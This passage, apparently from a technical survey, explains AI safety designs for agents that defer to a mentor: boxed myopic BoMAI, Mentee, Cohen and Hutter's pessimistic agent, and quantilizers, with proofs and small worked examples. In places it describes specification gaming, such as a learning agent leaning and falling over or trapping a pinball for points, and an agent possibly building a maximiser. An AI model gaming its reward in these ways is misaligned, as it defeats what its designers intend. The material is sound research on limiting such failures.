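BoMAI is short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is "boxed" because its designers place it in a sealed room, to remove any reason for it to gain power outside, and "myopic" because it maximises only the reward of the current episode. The results about its performance don't depend on the room.

Before each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model with the highest posterior probability, written $\hat\nu_i$, and computes the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes the episode's total reward in that model. It then either follows $\pi^*$ or lets the mentor choose every action for the whole episode.

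To make this choice, the agent needs beliefs about the mentor as well as about the world. It starts with a class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies that the mentor might have and a prior weight for each. Every episode changes its beliefs about the world, but only the mentor's own actions are evidence about the mentor. Let $w(\nu,\pi)$ be the current credence in the pair of world-model $\nu$ and mentor policy $\pi$, and let $w'(\nu,\pi)$ be the credence after one more episode with the mentor in control. The expected information gain and the query probability are

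$$\mathrm{IG}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\nu,\pi}w'(\nu,\pi)\log\frac{w'(\nu,\pi)}{w(\nu,\pi)}\Big],\qquad p=\min\{1,\eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}.$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. The expectation is over everything that could happen in the episode under the agent's beliefs. The designer chooses the positive constant $\eta$.

Suppose an episode is a single delivery and the robot gives credence one half to each of its two worlds, "clear" and "flooded". It also gives credence one half to each of two possible drivers, one who always takes the underpass and one who always takes the bridge. Watching one trip would show which driver it has, a gain of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the driver took the underpass, which has probability one half, the parcel's arrival time would also be evidence about flooding and would add 0.28 on average. The expected gain is therefore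 0.83. With $\eta=0.5$, the robot asks with probability 0.42.

Now suppose the robot asks, the driver takes the underpass, and the parcel is late. The robot's credence in "clear" falls to 0.11, so it takes the bridge from then on. It learns nothing about the underpass from its own trips over the bridge, but another trip by the driver would still have an expected gain of 0.11, so the robot keeps asking with probability 0.055, or about once in 18 trips. If the world is in fact clear and the driver's next two parcels arrive on time, the credence rises to 0.36 and then to 0.72, and the robot switches to the underpass.

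A fixed schedule of queries would be simpler, but it can miss rare events. Suppose that some feature of the job appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and that the agent asks at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. It will then ask at these steps only about once on average over its whole lifetime. In the paper on Mentee, Cohen and colleagues make the same objection to random exploration on a fixed schedule and note that making the exploration probability decay more slowly doesn't help, because the events could be rarer still. An agent that tracks its uncertainty about the special steps has a higher expected information gain when one comes up, so it is more likely to ask then.

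The query rule does not depend on expected reward, which makes it useful against bad priors. The agent with the dogmatic prior is about 99% sure that any action other than doing nothing leads to zero reward forever, so it never tests the threat. Suppose it knows that its mentor would act, and that the mentor's first action would reveal whether the threat is real. A query then has an expected information gain of 0.056. With $\eta=0.5$, the agent asks about once in 36 episodes, and the first answer shows that the threat is false.

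In this example, the agent hands over control even though it is almost certain that the result will be disastrous. Whether asking is safe depends entirely on the mentor. Cohen and colleagues accept this and write that there would be no point in leaving exploration to a mentor we couldn't trust to avoid the harm. They also consider a mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions, which would interfere less with a successful agent, but they prefer a mentor who acts. A person may never carry out a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is unfamiliar, but may still fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

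The rule and the proofs don't require the mentor to be human. A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) asked why an early version of BoMAI didn't explore by itself. Cohen replied that BoMAI will eventually do at least as well as whatever policy does the exploring, so a human explorer leads to human-level reward. He considered the cleverer automatic explorers unsafe because of their "insatiable curiosity".

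### The assumptions and the four theorems

The proofs need two assumptions. The first is realizability, for both the mentor's policy and the environment. One way to ensure this would be to let $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ both contain all computable functions. The second is that the priors have finite entropy, meaning the agent's initial uncertainty is a finite amount of information. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have an entropy of 2 bits. Weights proportional to $1/(n\ln^2 n)$ also have a finite sum, but their entropy is infinite, so the proofs don't cover them.

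Writing $p_i$ for the query probability in episode $i$ and $\pi^B$ for BoMAI's policy, including its queries, Cohen and colleagues prove four results about performance:

| Theorem | Statement |
|---|---|
| Limited Exploration | The expected value of $\sum_i p_i^2$ is finite |
| On-Human-Policy Optimal Prediction | For episodes in which the mentor acts, the probabilities in $\hat\nu_i$ converge to the true ones |
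| On-Star-Policy Optimal Prediction | For episodes in which $\pi^*$ acts, the probabilities in $\hat\nu_i$ converge to the true ones |
| Human-Level Intelligence | $\liminf_{i\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_{<i})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<i})\big]\ge 0$ |

The last three hold with probability 1. Both prediction theorems concern the largest error over every way the next episode could go, starting from the history BoMAI has actually produced.

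BoMAI can't feasibly be computed for a large class of world-models, because it has to simulate every one of them and also find the best plan for an episode. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that, even with only two actions to choose from, planning an episode of $m$ steps takes about $2^m$ evaluations, or about a billion for $m=30$. The commenter doubted that the result would be smarter than a group of $2^m$ humans, who could carry out the same search themselves. Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with a sampling method such as Monte Carlo tree search. He also expected the agent to use crude, fast world-models early in its life, because the prior at that time penalised slow ones. The published version penalises memory instead of time, so this second point doesn't directly apply to it. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues concede that BoMAI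 is "wildly intractable" and compare it with minimax, the exhaustive method for two-player games that came long before AlphaZero.

### From finite uncertainty to human-level reward

The proof starts from the fact that the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Its expected information gains, summed over all episodes, cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Since $p_i\le\eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i$, we have $p_i^2\le\eta\,p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$. The agent asks with probability $p_i$ and can't expect a negative gain when it doesn't ask, so $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$ is at most the information it expects to gain in episode $i$.

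These expectations are the agent's own. But the true pair of environment and mentor has weight $w(\mu)w(\pi^h)$ in the agent's beliefs, so no non-negative quantity can have a true expectation of more than $1/(w(\mu)w(\pi^h))$ times the agent's expectation. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{i}p_i^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)}.$$

For the robot with two worlds and two drivers, the entropy is $\ln 4$ and the true pair has weight 1/4, so the right-hand side is 2.77 when $\eta=0.5$. On average, the robot's query probability is therefore 0.1 or more in at most 277 episodes. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the expected number of queries in the first 10,000 episodes is at most $\sqrt{2.77\times10{,}000}$, or about 167. The bound grows quickly with the size of the class. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the bound contains a factor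 of about $10^{301}$.

Cohen and colleagues say the theorem essentially means that the query probability falls faster than $1/\sqrt i$. This is not strictly true, because the sum of the squared probabilities can be finite even if the probability occasionally jumps well above this rate, as long as the jumps become rare enough.

Fewer queries could also mean that the agent has become confident in something false. The proof rules this out by showing that the credence in the true pair cannot drift down to zero. The expected value of 1 divided by this credence stays the same from one episode to the next. For example, if the courier robot starts with credence 0.5 in the clear world, which is the true one, the inverse is 2. After a trip through the underpass, the inverse falls to 1.22 with probability 0.9 and rises to 9 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is still 2. A non-negative quantity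 with this property, called a martingale, converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the credence in the true pair stays above some positive number $z$. By a standard inequality for martingales, the chance that this credence ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%.

The next step connects prediction errors with queries. Suppose that, for some possible course of the next episode with the mentor in control, the probability in $\hat\nu_i$ differs from the true one by at least $\varepsilon$. The agent must then consider this course of events possible, with probability at least $z\varepsilon$. If it happened, Bayes' rule would noticeably shift the odds between $\hat\nu_i$ and the true environment. The agent therefore expects to learn something from a query, and the proof obtains

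$$p_i\;\ge\;\min\Big\{1,\;\tfrac12\,\eta\,z^3\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\big)^2\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't change over time, while $p_i$ goes to zero. So errors of size $\varepsilon$ can occur in only finitely many episodes, and the agent's predictions about the mentor become accurate even though it hardly ever watches the mentor any more.

Predictions about the agent's own policy are easier to get right, because the agent tests them whenever it acts. The predictions of the most probable model in a Bayesian class are known to converge to the truth on the data the learner sees. As the agent queries the mentor less often, these data come almost entirely from $\pi^*$.

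Only one comparison remains. BoMAI chose $\pi^*$ because no policy earns more in $\hat\nu_i$, so in the long run

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\;\approx\;V^{\pi^*}_{\hat\nu_i}\;\ge\;V^{\pi^h}_{\hat\nu_i}\;\approx\;V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}.$$

If the agent kept falling short of the mentor by more than $\varepsilon$, at least one of the two approximations would have to be off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ again and again, which has probability zero. An agent that knows what the mentor would earn and what its own plan will earn would notice that it was doing worse and switch to a better plan. The middle inequality holds for any agent in its own expectation, however wrong its beliefs. The queries make it meaningful because they bring the agent's estimates for both policies close to the true values.

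### How long the limit may take

The proof gives no useful estimate of when the agent becomes reliable. In the same small example, if the credence in the true pair never drops below its initial 1/4, a prediction error of 0.1 guarantees a query probability of only about one in a million. Combined with the bound of 2.77, this allows an expected 2.6 trillion episodes with such errors. The robot will learn much faster than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

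The agent can't infer its reliability from the query probability either. The inequality contains $z$, which depends on how much credence the true model has received, and the agent doesn't know which of its models is true. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't determine the factor between expected information gain and prediction error. They suggest that users dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance. Users can judge the rewards BoMAI has earned so far, but they can't infer from a low query rate how it will do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues accept that dismissing the mentor gives up any guarantee of further improvement. They also suggest saving the mentor's time by having many copies of BoMAI share one mentor.

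Commenters in the forum discussion raised the problem of the limit mainly in relation to BoMAI's safety, but the same reasoning applies to its performance. One noted that a misleading world-model could cause trouble any finite number of times, losing some probability each time, and that the argument assumes nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Another asked for a concrete bound on the waiting time. Cohen had none but didn't expect the wait to be impractically long.

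He had suggested elsewhere in the discussion that the mentor could control all of the first $E$ episodes. This would remove some of the early risk, but he admitted that it would also delay some of the learning, because the agent's predictions about its own policy can be tested only when the agent acts.

Cohen's most detailed reply concerns agents with limited computing power. Suppose the agent considers only world-models that run within a fixed computing budget, and we treat the best such model's probabilities as the true ones. The same theorems would then apply, and the agent would reach its limit much sooner, at a lower level of performance. He expected this level to be high enough in practice once the budget exceeded that of the human brain. He called the argument "shady", and it does have a gap. The martingale step relies on the data coming from one of the agent's models. If they don't,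 nothing prevents the credence in the best available model from going to zero, and the agent may stop asking while its predictions about the mentor are still wrong.

### Doing better than the mentor

The Human-Level Intelligence theorem sets only a lower limit on BoMAI's performance. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI would be "vastly superhuman", because it draws every conclusion that its observations support and no human comes close to that. For example, if the operator supplied enough data about cancer, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was not very good at studying cancer. A commenter on the forum asked why someone with a great model of physics shouldn't use it to simulate a human and give the simulation a long time to think. Cohen answered that he expected BoMAI to be vastly superhuman, though he hadn't proved it, and much more competitive than such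 a simulation. The commenter replied that this depends on how long the simulated human gets to think.

The courier robot shows why the speculation can't be a theorem without further assumptions. Suppose that the world is clear, that the robot initially finds "flooded" slightly more likely, and that the driver takes the bridge on the first trip the robot watches. The robot now knows that this driver always takes the bridge, so it expects to learn nothing from another query and never asks again. It also takes the bridge and delivers 60% of its parcels on time, the same as the driver, although it would deliver 90% on time through the underpass. It misses the better route because it lacks data that a different mentor would have provided, not because its reasoning is flawed.

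With a worse mentor, the same robot can do better than the person it learns from. If the driver always uses a flooded underpass, only 20% of the parcels arrive on time. After enough trips, the robot is nearly certain that the underpass is flooded and takes the bridge, which triples the success rate. So BoMAI surpasses mentors whose mistakes are visible in its data, but it may never discover an opportunity if neither its mentor's actions nor its own plans include it.

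### Mentee

BoMAI has no reason to prepare for anything after the current episode, which limits what it can do. Mentee has no episodes and maximises the discounted reward over its whole future. It decides at every step whether to ask the mentor, so the mentor has to be ready to take over in the middle of a manoeuvre, perhaps for a single step.

Mentee also plans with the full mixture $\xi$ instead of the most probable model. If the courier robot has credence 0.55 in the clear world, BoMAI plans as though the underpass were certainly clear and takes it, with an average success rate of 0.585 under the robot's beliefs. Mentee takes the bridge, which has a success rate of 0.6. In the forum discussion, Cohen argued that using a single model is safer because a group of misleading world-models with a combined credence of a tenth, or even a fiftieth, might control an agent that averages over all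 models. Such models can't combine their influence if the agent uses only the most probable one.

Without episodes, the agent needs another way to decide how far ahead to look for information. The driver may need ten steps to reach a depot that the robot has never seen, and the first nine might teach it nothing. Mentee therefore considers stretches of every length $m$. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information that the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ consecutive steps by the mentor. The query probability at step $t$ is

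$$\beta(h_{<t})=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\}.$$

The weights for a given $m$ add up to at most $1/(m(m+1))$, which is 1/2 for single steps, 1/6 for pairs and 1/110 for stretches of ten. Over all $m$ they add up to at most 1, so $\beta$ is a valid probability. Because of the sum over $k$, an estimate that a ten-step stretch would be informative, made when the stretch began, continues to raise the query probability for the next nine steps, so the mentor always has some chance of controlling the whole stretch.

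The theorems for Mentee resemble those for BoMAI. With probability 1, $\beta(h_{<t})$ goes to zero and Mentee matches its mentor in the limit. The assumptions about priors are the same, and the proof again goes from finite entropy to fading queries, then to accurate predictions, and then to a planner that would detect if it did worse than the mentor. However, the theorem about queries is weaker because it gives no rate at which $\beta$ falls. The proof shows that the sum of squares is finite for the part of $\beta$ that comes from single steps, but for stretches of $m$ steps it bounds only the sum of the $(m+1)$th powers.

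Mentee's theorem also assumes that the effective horizon stays bounded over time, so that accurate predictions over a fixed number of steps imply accurate values. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but Leike's regret bound uses discounts whose effective horizon grows without bound. The two results therefore can't be combined to show that regret against the mentor is sublinear.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the horizon is 459 steps. The proof relies on the mentor sometimes controlling 459 steps in a row, and its lower bound on the probability of this is at most about $10^{-3666}$. Any positive bound is enough to prove a limit theorem, but one this small is useless to someone who wants to know when to trust the agent.

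Cohen and colleagues claim that only Mentee's exploration is safe, not the agent as a whole. When Mentee doesn't ask the mentor, it follows its own plan, and it may generalise badly and destroy itself. If its prior makes a lever that permanently ends all reward look attractive, it may pull the lever before it has ever asked, and the theorem would still hold.

In settings with a limited number of recognisable states, an agent can follow a stricter rule. Cohen and colleagues mention an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. In the general setting, the complete history never repeats, so this rule would never let the agent act on its own.

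### How quickly information gain shrinks

Cohen and colleagues use a bandit problem to illustrate how expected information gain declines. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses between levers that pay off with unknown probabilities. Here there are two levers, each pays 1 or 0, and at first the agent considers every success probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. If a lever has paid off in exactly half of $n$ pulls, the expected information gain from the next pull works out to

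$$\ln 2-\sum_{j=n/2+2}^{n+2}\frac1j.$$

| Earlier pulls of the lever | Expected gain from the next pull |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 |

For large $n$, the gain is close to $1/(2n)$. The lever still pays off about half the time, so the next result is as unpredictable as before, but it barely changes the agent's estimate. This is why the agent doesn't keep asking just because a mentor or an environment is random.

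If a mentor chooses the levers, the gain also depends on which one the mentor is likely to pull. Suppose the agent has seen 100 pulls of the first lever and none of the second, and knows that the mentor pulls the second only once in 100 steps. The expected gain from a query is then about 0.007, although a pull of the second lever would yield 0.193. The agent therefore seldom asks and may never learn much about the second lever. The guarantee allows this because the mentor rarely pulls that lever.

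The same formula applies to the mentor's habits. Suppose queries are the agent's only way to learn how often the mentor pulls the first lever. If it asks with a probability equal to the expected gain, which is about $1/(2n)$ after $n$ queries, the number of queries grows roughly like $\sqrt t$. After a million steps, it will have made about 1,000 queries, and its query probability will have fallen to about 0.0005.

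The theorems don't quite cover this example. An agent that considers every probability between 0 and 1 has an infinite amount to learn, because it can always work out another decimal place. The query probability still goes to zero, but the sum of its squares grows logarithmically, without limit. A prior with finite entropy keeps this sum finite.

### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some cells are walls. Others contain dispensers, which are at least five moves from the start and give a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell contains a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that enters a trap receives a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoids the traps but otherwise moves at random.

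The agents aren't given the layout, so for each cell they start by assigning equal probability to its being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Mentee also has to learn the mentor's policy. It assumes that in each cell the mentor chooses at random from some fixed set of directions. There are 15 such sets for each cell and therefore $15^{100}$ possible policies, but Mentee can update its beliefs cell by cell, which keeps the computation small. All the agents plan with Monte Carlo tree search, using 1,200 samples and looking six steps ahead.

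Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged a higher reward than its mentor and than three agents that explore by themselves: Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. It let the mentor act in 6.7% (± 2.5 percentage points) of the steps. The other three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues report that Mentee's query probability fell slowly, and that the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser and Mentee was then slow to return.

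The comparison with the exploring agents mostly reflects how often each agent falls into a trap. If one run in 20 ends in a trap near the start, the average is negative even if the agent earns 0.75 per step in all the others. Mentee does well here because it initially gives each unknown cell a 1/4 probability of being a trap, and the possible loss of 30 per step is far greater than the reward from any dispenser. Its own plans therefore tend to avoid unknown cells, while the mentor shows it safe ones, some of which contain dispensers. It can then stay near a dispenser while the mentor wanders off. Its caution would help less in a world where most traps looked like harmless cells it had already seen.

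The result shows that Mentee can exceed its mentor, which the theorem leaves open. But this mentor is easy to beat because it moves at random among safe cells and doesn't try to collect reward, so a skilled human would be a harder test. The experiment also satisfies realizability by design, since the mentor's real policy is one of the $15^{100}$ that Mentee considers, whereas nobody could list every policy that a human driver might have.

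Twenty runs are too few to establish that Mentee is safe. Even if none ended in a trap, the probability of falling into one could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Cohen and colleagues used one random seed for the published figures and report similar results for several others.

The experiment doesn't test the query rule separately either. None of the three exploring agents had access to the mentor, so we can't tell from the results how much of Mentee's advantage comes from asking at informative moments and how much from simply having a safe mentor. An agent that asked at random in 6.7% of steps and otherwise planned the same way would have been a useful comparison.

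## Guarding against errors in the world-model or the reward

Mentee may pull a fatal lever before it ever asks its mentor. It plans with the average of its world-models, so a few models that predict a high reward from the lever can outweigh those that predict it is fatal. Even an agent with a perfect world-model can do harm if its reward leaves out something people care about. Researchers have proposed agents that plan for the worst plausible world, and agents that stay close to what a human would do to limit the damage from a mistaken plan.

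### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that plans for the worst case, with a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 to set how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by their current credence and takes them from the top until their total exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value in this top set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$, is as high as possible:

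$$\pi^\beta_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose the courier robot has credence 0.7 that the roads are dry and 0.3 that they are icy. Plan A is to take the quay road, which is fast when dry and terrible when icy. Plan B is to take the main road.

| Plan | Value if dry | Value if icy | Average | Lowest value, $\beta=0.8$ | Lowest value, $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
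| A (quay) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B (main road) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises the average chooses A. A pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.8$ chooses B, because the dry world alone doesn't have enough credence and the agent must also consider the icy one. With $\beta=0.6$, the dry world has enough credence, so the pessimistic agent chooses A.

A low $\beta$ can make the agent more reckless than one that averages over world-models. If plan A were worth 0.7 when dry and 0 when icy, its average would be 0.49 and the averaging agent would switch to B. The agent with $\beta=0.6$ would still choose A, because it ignores the icy world. At the other extreme, an agent that considered every world-model in a large class would, for every plan, find one in which that plan ends in disaster, so all plans would look equally bad. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by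 Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it needs a mentor to explore for it. This agent defers to the mentor when the mentor might earn more reward, whereas BoMAI and Mentee defer when they expect to gain information. To decide, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and calculates the value $X$ of that mentor in that world. It defers if $X$ exceeds its own pessimistic value $Y$ by more than a random positive number $Z$, which could be uniform between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever $Y=0$.

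In the example with $\beta=0.8$, $Y$ is 0.5. Suppose the robot knows that its mentor always takes the quay road. With probability 0.7 it draws the dry world, which gives $X=0.9$. It then asks for help when $Z$ is below 0.4, which has probability 0.2. If it draws the icy world, it doesn't ask. The robot therefore asks with probability 0.14, or about once in seven trips. If the values in the table are chances of arriving on time, one on-time delivery by the mentor raises the credence in dry roads to 0.95. The top set then contains only the dry world, and the robot starts using the quay road without help.

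Like BoMAI's rule, this one lets the agent overcome the false threat in the dogmatic prior. If doing nothing yields a reward of 0.02 and the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent draws a harmless world about once in 100 steps and then asks the mentor with probability 0.44, so it asks about once in 230 steps.

### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for both the environment and the mentor's policy, but unlike the proofs for BoMAI and Mentee, theirs don't require priors with finite entropy. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive number, so a late parcel would have to pay 0.01, say, instead of 0. They prove that, with probability 1,

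$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\ge0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_t\to0,$$

where $\pi^h$ is the mentor's policy and $\theta_t$ is the probability of a query at step $t$. As with BoMAI and Mentee, the theorem gives no waiting time. Cohen and Hutter write that they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, except for bounds on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy.

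The proof relies on a lemma that all models in the top set eventually merge with the truth, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities and the true ones, over all possible future events, goes to zero. In the long run, each model either merges with the truth or loses all its credence. With infinitely many models, this isn't enough to prove the lemma, because a new wrong model could enter the top set each time an old one dropped out. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of the individual credences add up to 1. A finite number of models therefore ends up with more than $\beta$ of the credence, and since each of them keeps some credence forever, each must merge with the truth.

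Like Leike's convergence result, the lemma covers only what the agent will observe given how it actually behaves. If nobody ever drives along the quay, a false model in which the quay is deadly can stay in the top set indefinitely.

Predictions about the mentor need a further argument. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the mentor's value keeps exceeding the agent's by 0.07. The probability that the agent asks for help then doesn't shrink to zero, so the mentor sometimes controls several steps in a row. The models in the top set learn to predict the mentor's rewards accurately over one step, then over two, and so on. If the mentor's advantage came from these early steps, imitating the mentor for that long would have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own plan, which is impossible because the agent chose the plan with the highest pessimistic value. The advantage would have to come from later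 and later rewards, but rewards more than 34 steps away carry less than 3% of the total weight, which is too little to account for a gap of 0.07.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5. They prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however close $\beta$ is to 1. So making the agent more pessimistic doesn't make it indistinguishable from its mentor, as they had wondered it might.

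### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Let $E$ be the event that the robot drives into the harbour. One of the agent's world-models, $\mu_E$, is identical to the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as the robot stays out of the water, both models make the same predictions, so the ratio of the agent's credences in them never changes.

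If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays in the top set. Any action that puts the robot in the harbour then has a pessimistic value of 0. The robot therefore chooses something else or, if every option has a pessimistic value of 0, asks its mentor. Written in terms of the prior weight of $\mu_E$, the theorem is

$$P\big(\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time}\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

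The remaining risk is that misleading evidence lowers the credence in the true environment, and with it the credence in $\mu_E$. The martingale inequality from the proof for BoMAI limits this risk. If $w(\mu_E)=0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.99999$. With $\beta=0.99$, the bound is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

Nobody has to tell the agent what a harbour is or that it should be careful about one. The class of world-models only has to contain $\mu_E$, which it does if checking whether $E$ has happened takes no more time and memory than the class allows.

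But someone has to choose $\beta$, and they can't calculate $w(\mu_E)$ for a disaster they haven't thought of. For any $\beta$ below 1, some events are so complicated that their $\mu_E$ has too little weight for the theorem to apply. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses all the actions. The agent's credence in the true environment can then be much higher by the time it starts acting, which improves the bound.

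The theorem also applies equally to bad, good and neutral events. For example, let $E$ be the arrival of step 1,000. No action can prevent it, so if the corresponding $\mu_E$ is in the top set, every option has a pessimistic value of 0 and the robot has to ask. A very high $\beta$ therefore leads to queries at many harmless milestones, although Cohen and Hutter prove that queries for this reason eventually stop.

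Planning is as impractical as it is for BoMAI. With two actions, two possible outcomes per step and an effective horizon of 44 steps, Cohen and Hutter's algorithm evaluates about $3\times10^{26}$ sequences.

The protection ends once the event has happened. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels on time, and the mentor once sped past a school. Speeding past the school is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem does not rule out the robot doing it on every trip, even if the mentor would do it only once a year.

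### Quantilizers

We can limit how often an agent does something harmful by tying its action probabilities to a human's. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a method in a 2016 workshop paper on agents she called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one, and a utility function that may be wrong. As in Kosoy's protocol, the agent samples from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, here ranked by expected utility.

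The columns of the next table give the percentage of trips on which each chooser takes each route. The utility function depends only on speed, so it ranks the quay first and the main road last.

| Route | Human driver | Quantilizer, $q=0.5$ | Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quay | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Underpass | 9 | 18 | 90 | 0 |
| Bridge | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Main road | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

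A quantilizer never takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the human does. Let $c(a)\ge0$ be the harm that action $a$ causes and that the utility function overlooks, and let $Q$ be the quantilizer's distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\pi^h(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^h}[c].$$

The bound holds for every possible $c$, so nobody needs to know what the utility function left out. If a person makes a disastrous choice once in a million decisions and $q=0.01$, the quantilizer makes it at most once in 10,000.

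This bounds the harm, but the quantilizer must also gain enough utility to make up for it. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems in a form that allows the comparison. The true value is the explicit utility minus the hidden cost, and the hidden cost of the person's behaviour averages at most $k$. Suppose the explicit utilities of the person's plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hidden cost averages exactly $k$. The person's true value is then $0.5-k$. The top fraction $q$ of plans has an average utility of $1-q/2$, so the quantilizer's true value is at least

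$$1-\frac q2-\frac kq .$$

With $k=0.005$, the person gets 0.495. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ gets at least 0.90. With $q=0.01$, the guarantee falls to 0.495, equal to the person's value, and with $q=0.001$ it is about −4. In this example, the guarantee is at least as high as the person's value exactly when $k\le q/2$. To choose $q$, a designer would therefore have to estimate the hidden cost, even though that cost consists of things the designer left out.

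Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee if the utility function can overlook harms of any size but no benefits. Carey shows that this condition matters. Suppose a person takes two actions equally often, and one has a hidden harm of 1,000 while the other has a hidden benefit of 1,000. The person breaks even, but a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ may take only the harmful action. If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only an exact imitator has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harms have a known maximum, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising.

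Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a reward that differs from what the designer wants. In one, a jumping robot should move forward but is rewarded for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean and fall over. In a pinball game, trapping the ball between two bumpers earns a high score, but the designer objects to it. Quantilizers outperformed the reward-maximising agents in all three environments. Compared with imitating the human demonstrations, they did somewhat worse in two environments and clearly better only in the jumping task with $q=0.01$.

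These results don't follow the theory closely. The theorem applied only in the pinball game, and quantilizing didn't beat imitation there. A lack of data may be part of the reason. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating only the best-scoring demonstrations, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

MIRI mentions another objection, that an agent looking for a good enough plan might build a maximiser to do the work. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people hardly ever would. This protection still depends on having the right distribution of human actions, and it isn't clear how to build a quantilizer for difficult tasks. A proponent of risk-averse AI, in a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A crude substitute is to draw 100 actions from a person and take the one with the highest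 utility. No action then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was for the person, but the person has to suggest 100 actions for each decision.

### One choice or many

The bound weakens if the agent quantilizes every decision separately. A person who makes a disastrous error once in a million decisions has a 1% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ can make such errors as often as once in 10,000 decisions, which gives it up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster over the same period. Its expected number of disasters is still at most 100 times the person's.

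The problem gets much worse if a disaster requires a combination of choices. Suppose the robot wrecks a lock gate if it turns left at each of 20 particular junctions, and the driver turns left or right with equal probability at each. The driver's probability of wrecking the gate is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ at each junction may turn left every time, because it can double the probability of each left turn from 0.5 to 1. Over $n$ separate choices, a quantilizer's probability of making a given sequence is at most $q^{-n}$ times the human's. With $q=0.01$, three choices are enough to raise a probability of one in a million to 1.

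An agent could instead rank complete 20-junction routes and sample once from the top half. It would then wreck the gate at most twice as often as the driver does, but it would also improve less. A factor of 100 over a whole lifetime is only enough to determine six 50:50 choices, since seven would require a factor of $2^7 = 128$. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

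### Limits on divergence from a human policy

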